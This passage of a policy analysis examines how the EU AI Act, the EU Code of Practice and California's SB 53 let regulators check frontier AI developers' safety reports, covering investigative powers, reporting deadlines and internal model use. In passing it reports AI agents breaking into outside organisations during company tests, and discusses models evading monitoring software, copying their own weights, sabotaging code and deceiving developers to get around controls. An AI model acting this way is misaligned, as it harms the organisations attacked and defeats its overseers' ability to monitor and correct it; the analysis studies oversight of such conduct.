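Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider sees the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole evidence file without redactions, under confidentiality terms. They may therefore eventually read documents that an employee gave the Commission, though in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents if disclosure would do too much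 harm to whoever supplied them.

Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market-surveillance regulation (recital reproduced on Springlex, 2024). Authorities must give exact reasons for their decisions, explain how to challenge them and normally allow at least ten working days for comments. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it.

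### No power to enter premises or question staff

Neither the Act's articles on models nor the implementing regulation lets the Commission enter a developer's offices or interview its employees. The Commission's access to the model is very broad, but it is for evaluation and doesn't obviously extend to the company's records of its own past tests. Officials would need those records if they suspected that someone had invented or omitted a result. To get them, the Commission has to ask under Article 91 and trust the company to search properly.

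EU legislators wrote stronger powers into the Omnibus. Its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) adds Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to preserve documents. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these powers to 2 August 2026.

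But Article 75a covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, which the Act regulates separately from the models inside them. The AI Office supervises most products that run on their maker's own model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms. It could inspect a developer's Dublin office to check whether a chatbot breaks the Act's rules on products, but not to check whether the developer had tested the underlying model properly under Article 55.

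If inspectors looking into a chatbot found a damning test log, the Commission could probably use it to start asking questions about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are in the same regulation. A court would be less tolerant if the chatbot had only been a pretext for investigating the model. The logs may not be in the EU anyway, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's are in London.

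The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission much the same inspection powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can enter their premises, demand explanations of their algorithms and question staff during an inspection. Outside an inspection it can interview only people who agree to talk, so even under this law it has no equivalent of an American subpoena for sworn testimony. The platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year.

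| | General-purpose models | Products running on the provider's own model | Very large online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | AI Act, Articles 75a–75c and 99 | Digital Services Act |
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Yes, including weights | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff | No | During inspections | During inspections, or with consent |
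| Independent audit | No, but the Commission can appoint testers | The AI Office can appoint auditors | Every year |
| Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of turnover |

Article 101 authorises the Commission to fine model providers but not to impose daily penalties, even though it covers how to set the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment". This matters if a company stalls, because a daily penalty grows until the company answers, while a fine is a single sum that the Commission can impose only after preliminary findings and a hearing.

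### The first four months

The Commission gained its powers days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it soon used Article 91 to request information from providers. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, and companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that week that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that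 more than thirty providers received requests, and attributes the figure to a Commission briefing on 1 September.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under other EU laws and the new Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must not be misleading. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, and it requires the provider to supply the information. A company that refused could cite the letter's title in its defence, but it would probably lose.

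By October the Office was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. An obvious difficulty is that the agents were running in the companies' own tests.

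The Commission asked for more information in November. According to a report relayed by Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Some of the answers will be easy to check, because a victim in the EU can confirm that someone broke into its systems. The number of incidents will be harder to verify, since a company may be the only one to know about an attack that failed or that the target never noticed.

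On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported that formal probes of both companies could open that month. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine but would not give the Commission new investigative powers, because the implementing regulation already lets it demand information and test models before proceedings open.

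There is no public record of a model evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93, formal proceedings or a fine. This is fairly good evidence that the Commission has not fined anyone, since a fine would be hard to keep secret, but weaker evidence that it has not evaluated a model. The Commission has to publish its final decisions about AI products under the Omnibus, but the Act's articles on models contain no similar duty, so it could have asked for access to a model without announcing it.

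According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Whistleblowers are particularly valuable to an authority that can't question staff, because an engineer can tell the Office that a log exists and the Commission can then request that specific log.

### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

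When the powers took effect, the unit responsible for them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the Commission did write to more than thirty providers, the unit had about one person per company for all its work, including any model testing. In May, Christoph argued that the Office was badly under-resourced for its task and that very few independent evaluators could assess a frontier model. He cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

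The Omnibus adds to the Office's workload by making it responsible for many AI products. It also entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still has to compete for funding. In November, Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

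Critics also doubt that the Commission is politically free to act. Most of the companies it would confront are American. In September 2025 President Trump threatened trade retaliation after the Commission fined Google in a competition case. Withdrawing a leading American model from the EU would be a much bigger provocation, and it would also annoy the European businesses that use the model every day. A commissioner might reasonably prefer to request more information from the company instead.

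The Commission has publicly replied that it is ready to act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that publicly mentioning a recall in connection with specific incidents was new. However, the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

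The Commission's side has better arguments than a spokesman's warning. The Commission sent its first requests within about three weeks and followed up when it found voluntary disclosures inadequate, which suggests it is not timid. A small office can make a large company do much of the work by asking detailed questions under threat of a fine. The Commission can also hire outside testers and demand the deep access to a model that helped auditors most in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. Political resistance may have eased as well. The summer's incidents made intervention easier to justify, and the Financial Times reported that Brussels hoped the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections would make Washington more open to global AI rules.

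The staffing objection seems the stronger of the two. Sending questions takes little work, and the Commission has shown that it will send them despite the politics. Checking whether the answers are true takes people who can read test logs, notice which ones are missing and run better tests, and 36 people could do that for only one or two companies at once. If the Commission evaluated only OpenAI and Anthropic, with one model from each, it would learn more about how reliable developers' reports are than it could from another thirty letters.

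Even then, the Commission would be slow to impose fines. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent, and the Commission imposed no fines in its first year of proceedings under that law. It opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would lead to a fine at the end of 2028. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

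## The EU Code of Practice and models used only inside the company

Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have agreed to report to the AI Office on their most capable models without being asked. However, the main report is due only when a model reaches the market, and it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

### A voluntary code with legal weight

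Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies do not have to sign the Code, but the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory still has the same legal duties under Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission supervises it differently. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says they will enjoy "increased trust". They could also expect smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers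 see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. It is odd to offer more trust to the companies whose reports most need checking, but the Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, this autumn.

In September 2026 the official list had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and was still absent, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories.

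A company that hasn't signed must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta must do it for safety as well. The obvious method is to compare each of the company's measures with the Code's and explain the differences. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* says the Code will be a benchmark for non-signatories too. A non-signatory has not promised to deliver a Model Report on release day, but it must still notify the Commission of its largest models, report serious incidents and produce its technical documentation on request.

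### What signatories send and what they keep

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets most of the deadlines below. The first deadline comes from the AI Act and applies to every provider.

| Document | When it reaches the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of the company knowing, which may be before training |
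| Safety framework, and any update | Within five business days of the company approving it |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approval; for the company's most capable models, normally at least every six months |
| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, then at least every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |
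| Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | Only on request |
| Records of key decisions about risk | Only on request |
| Extra samples from tests | Only on request |

The safety framework contains the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it will need as models become more capable, and its estimates of when it will reach the next level of risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year after release and record any failure to follow it. The chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but not this review. If a company recorded that it had skipped a promised test, the AI Office would therefore not see the record unless it asked.

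The Model Report is more useful for checking. It must describe how the company built and has used the model, and how the company intends it to behave. It must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and state the conditions in which that justification would fail. It must also give all evaluation results relevant to those risks. For these evaluations, it must explain how the company ran and scored the tests and tried to draw out the model's full abilities. Other parts cover the safeguards and their limitations, security, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

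An expert could often recognise a badly designed test from that much detail. For instance, the description should show if the model lacked the tools it has in daily work. Reading reports this closely takes staff. In July 2025 the chapter's chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but a year later the unit responsible for enforcement had 36.

Invented and omitted results are harder to catch. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a model got past the monitoring software in ten of 200 trials, but the company's report claims it never did. Five truly random samples would miss all ten failures about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, and a hundred would miss all ten less than 0.1% of the time. But the company draws the sample, and a company that had lied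 about the result would be unlikely to include transcripts that contradict its report. The Office would do better to request the complete log or choose the trial numbers itself.

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law prevents that. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The Code does not require the Office's approval before release, so the model may already have millions of users before officials finish reading the report.

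A company must also update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a near miss or a large change in what the model can do. If it plans to release a changed model, it must finish the new assessment first. The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the company considers it no riskier than a model it has already assessed.

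The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so poor internal monitoring postpones the deadline.

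Some of the material available on request has limits as evidence. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for ten years after release, which should help an official who doubts a result years later. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they need not compile this information until the Office asks for it, so the Office may receive an account written in response to its request.

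### Who else tests the model

Signatories must have outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks. The evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security. They must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions.

The company chooses the evaluators and has to explain its choice in the Model Report, but the AI Office has no right to approve or replace them. The chapter doesn't address whether an evaluator's fee counts as financial dependence. A small testing firm that earned most of its income from two developers would be a difficult case, because both the firm and the developers would know how much it needed the next contract.

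A company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so this exception could matter a good deal.

The Code also does not require outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. A company's new flagship should rarely qualify, but a cheaper version of an old one might. The company makes the comparison itself. The reference can be a model that was on sale before the Code appeared, or one that has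 been through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The Office need not have checked that report, so a mistake about one model could excuse several later ones from outside testing.

Evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal activity and a version without safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests, compared with the six days that outside researchers had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The company must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the Office directly. Reports from the evaluators are the better check, since they have less reason than the company to exaggerate what they were given.

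This falls short of an independent audit. Evaluators may see past results where appropriate, but they need not establish whether the company reported them truthfully. Confidentiality agreements can also keep the evaluators' findings out of the Model Report.

After release, signatories must give additional outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company again chooses these evaluators, using criteria it has published. But it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, so the AI Office may learn from a public paper what a Model Report left out.

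### When internal use counts as placing a model on the market

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act has no clause that expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers that have placed a model on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

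The Act can also apply to finished AI systems when a company puts them into service, which expressly includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Article 2(1)(a), on the Act's scope, mentions putting systems into service but not putting models into service.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, partly closes this gap. It says that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. It is unclear how this fits with the exception.

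The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, list ways to place a model on the market. The list, which the law firm Freshfields reproduces, includes APIs and mobile apps. It also includes a company's internal use of a model if what the company sells to others depends on that use or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers know which argument to expect.

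### A model that staff use before its release

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites a May 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

The argument for coverage is strongest for these models. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Similarly, signatories to the Code agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable, and under the Code's glossary, "use" includes signatories' own use of the model.

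The weakness is that the Model Report is not due until the model's release, even if the company has already been using the model internally for months. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model well above the EU threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, with an estimate of the computing involved and an explanation of the method. If it has no safety framework yet, it must approve one within four weeks of the notification. Its engineers start using the model in August, and the company releases it the following February, when the Model Report is due. For those six months the AI Office would know that the model existed and how the company planned to manage its risks, but might not have any test results.

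The report would then have to describe how the company had used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Office would receive this account too late to act on a danger in October, although signatories have agreed to report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

A company might reply that the Act does not apply before release, because Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo answers that this exclusion covers only work done before any deployment, internal or external, and so ends when staff start using the model for their jobs. That seems right for a model that routinely writes production code. It is less obvious for a model that engineers are testing for faults, and in practice they may test a model while also using it for their work.

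### A model the company never releases

If the company never sells the model, there is no release date on which a Model Report would be due. Whether one is required then depends on whether the internal use itself amounts to placing the model on the market. Pistillo examines both sides in detail and calls the question open, but leans towards the view that internal use is covered.

He finds the route through recital 97 the most persuasive. A model alone can do little work inside a company. To edit code or run experiments, it needs software that connects it to files, tools and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. When the company lets its European staff use that system, the company puts it into service, and under the recital, the model then counts as placed on the market. Almost any serious internal use in the EU would qualify.

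Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "commercial activity". The Commission's guide to EU product rules defines the phrase as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a company that gives a model to its own engineers is already making it available commercially. He admits that this reading would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which is a good reason to doubt it.

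Finally, he argues from the law's purpose that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker, specialised tools and ignore its most capable ones.

The main argument against coverage is the wording of Article 2(1)(a). Legislators included "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and a court may assume the omission was deliberate. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a reading of another recital that would widen the exemption for research, and a developer's lawyers could use it against him. He could reply that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* criticises the guidelines for quoting the recital's rule on integrated models without clarifying its limits.

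The Commission's position is narrower than Pistillo's. It counts internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights, which implies that some others don't count. A model that ranks job applicants at a Dublin office affects their rights, while one that summarises meetings probably isn't essential to a product. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe looks essential, but the company might argue that its engineers could write the code themselves or use a model already on the market. That argument is less believable when AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic.

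A developer could also keep the model out of Europe. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the company has not put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) still covers foreign providers of AI systems when someone uses the system's output in the EU, and Pistillo gives the example of a company sending research results to its European staff. But that clause covers AI systems rather than models, so the Commission would need a further argument to apply the safety duties for models.

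If internal use counts, the Model Report is due when that use begins, and the company must first complete a full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators. This gives developers a strong reason to prefer the narrower reading, in which internal use does not count. A developer that adopted this reading might also decide that it had no duty to notify the Commission of the training run, and the AI Office might then never learn that the model existed.

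### An unreleased model that helps to build a released one

Suppose a company trains a very large model and keeps it for its researchers. They use it to write training code, produce training data and test a smaller model, which the company then sells in Europe. The Act clearly covers the smaller model. The smaller model's Model Report must describe how the company trained it and on what data, so the larger model should appear there, at least in outline. The report must also outline how the company will develop the smaller model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

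None of this requires the company to assess what the larger model might do by itself, such as sabotaging the code it writes or copying its own weights. The Code's clause about using a model to develop other models concerns the model that the report is about, so it does not require this assessment either. A company may write one report for several models if it cannot explain one without the others, but it does not have to.

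The Commission has two plausible ways to reach the larger model. It could argue that using the larger model is an internal process essential to providing the smaller one, which is a strong argument if the product depends on the larger model's data or code. If the company made the smaller model by distillation, training it on the larger one's outputs, the Commission might instead treat the two as a single model, and the company would then have to assess the risks of both. The guidelines define "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends.

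The developer's best reply is that the larger model is a research tool. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission could answer that "before" implies a later release, and that this model will never have one. Article 2(6) separately exempts models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

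Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and he separates the two by the scale and purpose of the work, a test he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it under controlled conditions would count as scientific, while finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

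He acknowledges problems with both parts of the test. A project can be both enormous and scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of next year's product. But the words "specifically" and "sole" are probably enough to settle most real cases, because a general-purpose model that also writes product code and answers staff questions was not built only for science.

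The company's lawyers will consider all this before the Commission does. If they conclude that the larger model is a research tool, the company will not send a Model Report on it, and the AI Office may see only a line about it in the smaller model's report. An official who notices that line could still ask what the larger model is and who has been using it.

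## California's SB 53 and the reports it requires

Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 expressly covers a developer's use of its own models, so a company can't avoid the California law by keeping a model in-house. But the company only has to send the state its own summary of an assessment of such a model. The statute doesn't directly require that assessment, and no official has a duty to read the summary.

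### What developers publish and what they send in confidence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for four kinds of report. Developers publish two and send the other two in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency.

| Report | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it | Must officials review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
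| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public | No |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must include risk information | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | No |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
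| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. SB 53 sets no standard that the approach has to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. But a large developer must do what its framework promises and can face a penalty if it doesn't, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

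Smaller frontier developers must publish only a brief transparency report, which lists such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the system card they usually publish with a new model. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did.

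Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't give anyone a right to see that text. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a broader AI bill that would have given the Attorney General unredacted copies on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

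A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

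A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. For each reportable incident, the developer gives the date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a frontier model was involved. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, so it has no express duty to correct errors.

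### The internal-use clause

Section 22757.12(d) sets out the duty to report on internal use in a single sentence. A large developer must send the Office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the Office in writing.

Because SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of the risks of internal use, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law doesn't directly require developers to assess these risks. It requires a company to describe in its framework how it approaches assessing and managing them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to comply with that framework. A company that commits to quarterly assessments therefore has an enforceable duty to make them, while one that commits to an assessment whenever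 it judges that a model has become much more capable largely decides for itself when one is due.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer due to assess an internal model on 15 June could drop that commitment on 1 June, skip the assessment, and tell the public on 1 July. The law would not obviously prevent this, but the developer would have to publish its justification, and researchers and journalists read these documents closely.

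In another respect, the word "any" makes the duty broader. The risk summaries in a transparency report need to cover only assessments the company made under its framework. The internal-use clause has no such limit, so it also covers assessments by outside consultants and those a safety team made on its own initiative. If three teams have assessed the same coding agent and one is alarmed, the company must summarise all three assessments, including the alarming one.

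The clause seems to cover even assessments that found no material risk. The provision that sets up the Office's reporting channel refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk, which suggests that legislators wanted to hear about those assessments too. A developer's lawyer might argue that they are not assessments of catastrophic risk, because SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk, but that reading seems weak.

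SB 53 does not list what a summary of a risk assessment must contain. A company could send two sentences stating that it had assessed its internal coding agents and found the risk low. An official could not tell from them whether the company had tested the agents carefully for a month or discussed them for an afternoon. The company might have trouble defending so short a document as a summary, but the statute gives a court little basis for judging whether it is adequate.

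The company's schedule must be reasonable, but the Office has no power to approve or reject it. Even with quarterly summaries, the Office might not learn until April about the risks of a new model that staff started using in early January. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so secrecy terms in a defence contract could keep some internal uses out of the summaries.

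### What the Office can do with a summary

The Office must set up a confidential channel for the summaries, limit them to people with a specific need to know, and protect them from unauthorized access. It could do all of this without reading them, because SB 53 requires the Office to review developers' incident reports but imposes no similar duty for the summaries.

The Office probably reads the reports it collects, since collecting them would otherwise have little point. But an official who finds one unconvincing has no express power to obtain the assessment behind it or question the people who wrote it. The Office may not be able to solve this problem by issuing rules either, because SB 53 only lets it make rules designating federal standards that developers may follow in place of California's incident-reporting rules.

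SB 53 lets the Office and the Attorney General send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't expressly let the Office share the internal-use summaries. This is a problem because only the Attorney General can sue over a false summary, and developers don't send the summaries to the Attorney General.

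A court would probably allow the Office to show a suspicious summary to the Attorney General. State agencies ordinarily consult the state's lawyers, and the need-to-know rule does not specifically mention the Office's staff. Sending the summary to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be harder to justify, though its experts are better placed to judge it. The Attorney General can also subpoena documents under older California law, but first needs some reason to investigate.

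The public has little chance of noticing a problem with the summaries, because they are exempt from California's Public Records Act and the annual report that the Office must produce covers only critical safety incidents. If a company sent no summaries, people outside the Office might not find out.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a company can break it with a summary that is true in every sentence but leaves out the trials that went badly.

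The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. If a safety team's bad result never reaches the staff who write the summary, the writers are honest, but it is hardly reasonable for a company to report on its tests without asking the people who ran them. Unlike federal prosecutors under the 2023 executive order, the Attorney General would therefore not have to prove a deliberate lie.

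SB 53 has milder consequences, however. It contains no criminal penalties, and it doesn't require a named officer to certify the summary, though the Commerce Department's surveys typically did. The federal false-statements law would not ordinarily apply to a document sent to a state office.

The good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, so a company that fails to send a summary of an assessment cannot use it, even if it honestly forgot. The penalty clause separately covers failure to transmit a "compliant document", so the Attorney General might try to avoid the exception for false summaries too, by arguing that a summary that misdescribes an assessment does not comply. Judges might resist this argument, since it would leave the exception with almost no effect on the summaries.

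The text of SB 53 strongly suggests that the ban covers confidential documents, even though the law is mainly about public disclosure. The ban applies to any "statement", whereas the rule on redactions in the next subdivision applies only when a developer "publishes documents", so legislators limited a rule to published material when they wanted to. They also found that reporting should give "the government and the public" accurate information, and they instructed courts to interpret the law liberally. The ban was never in a bill that made every document public. The draft that introduced it had companies publish their internal-use assessments, which a developer could cite to argue that the ban covers only public documents, but the same draft also had companies send incident reports to the Attorney General.

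The ban may apply less clearly to incident reports. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, one person dies, and the company lies about how it happened. One death is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the company could argue that its statement wasn't about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could answer that the lie concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk, since losing control of a model is one way such a risk can arise. The Attorney General could also argue that filing a false report is a failure to report the incident "as required", which the penalty clause covers separately.

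Penalties depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company that repeated the same false claim in four quarterly summaries would seem to have committed four violations, for a maximum penalty of $4 million, or 0.8% of the revenue threshold for large developers.

The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban applies to smaller ones too. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General might still sue a smaller company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Penalties under that law are at most $2,500 per violation, so a court order to stop would probably matter more. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce criticised SB 53's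 focus on company size, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### How the bill changed during 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener amended SB 53 in July to put the recommendations into law.

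The July bill would have made developers' claims easier to check. According to an earlier *SB 53* analysis by the same Assembly committee, dated 16 July, the bill would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and explain how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. It would also have required them to disclose how much access outside evaluators received and any limits on what those evaluators could tell officials. The committee's amendments added a duty to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds.

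None of these provisions survived unchanged. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits and replaced published internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. They also directed incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General, the only one of the two that can sue.

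The argument for confidentiality was mostly about security. In July the trade groups compared publishing details of a company's cyber defences to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. *The California Report* had also advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. The Legislature agreed, finding that publishing internal-use assessments could threaten public safety.

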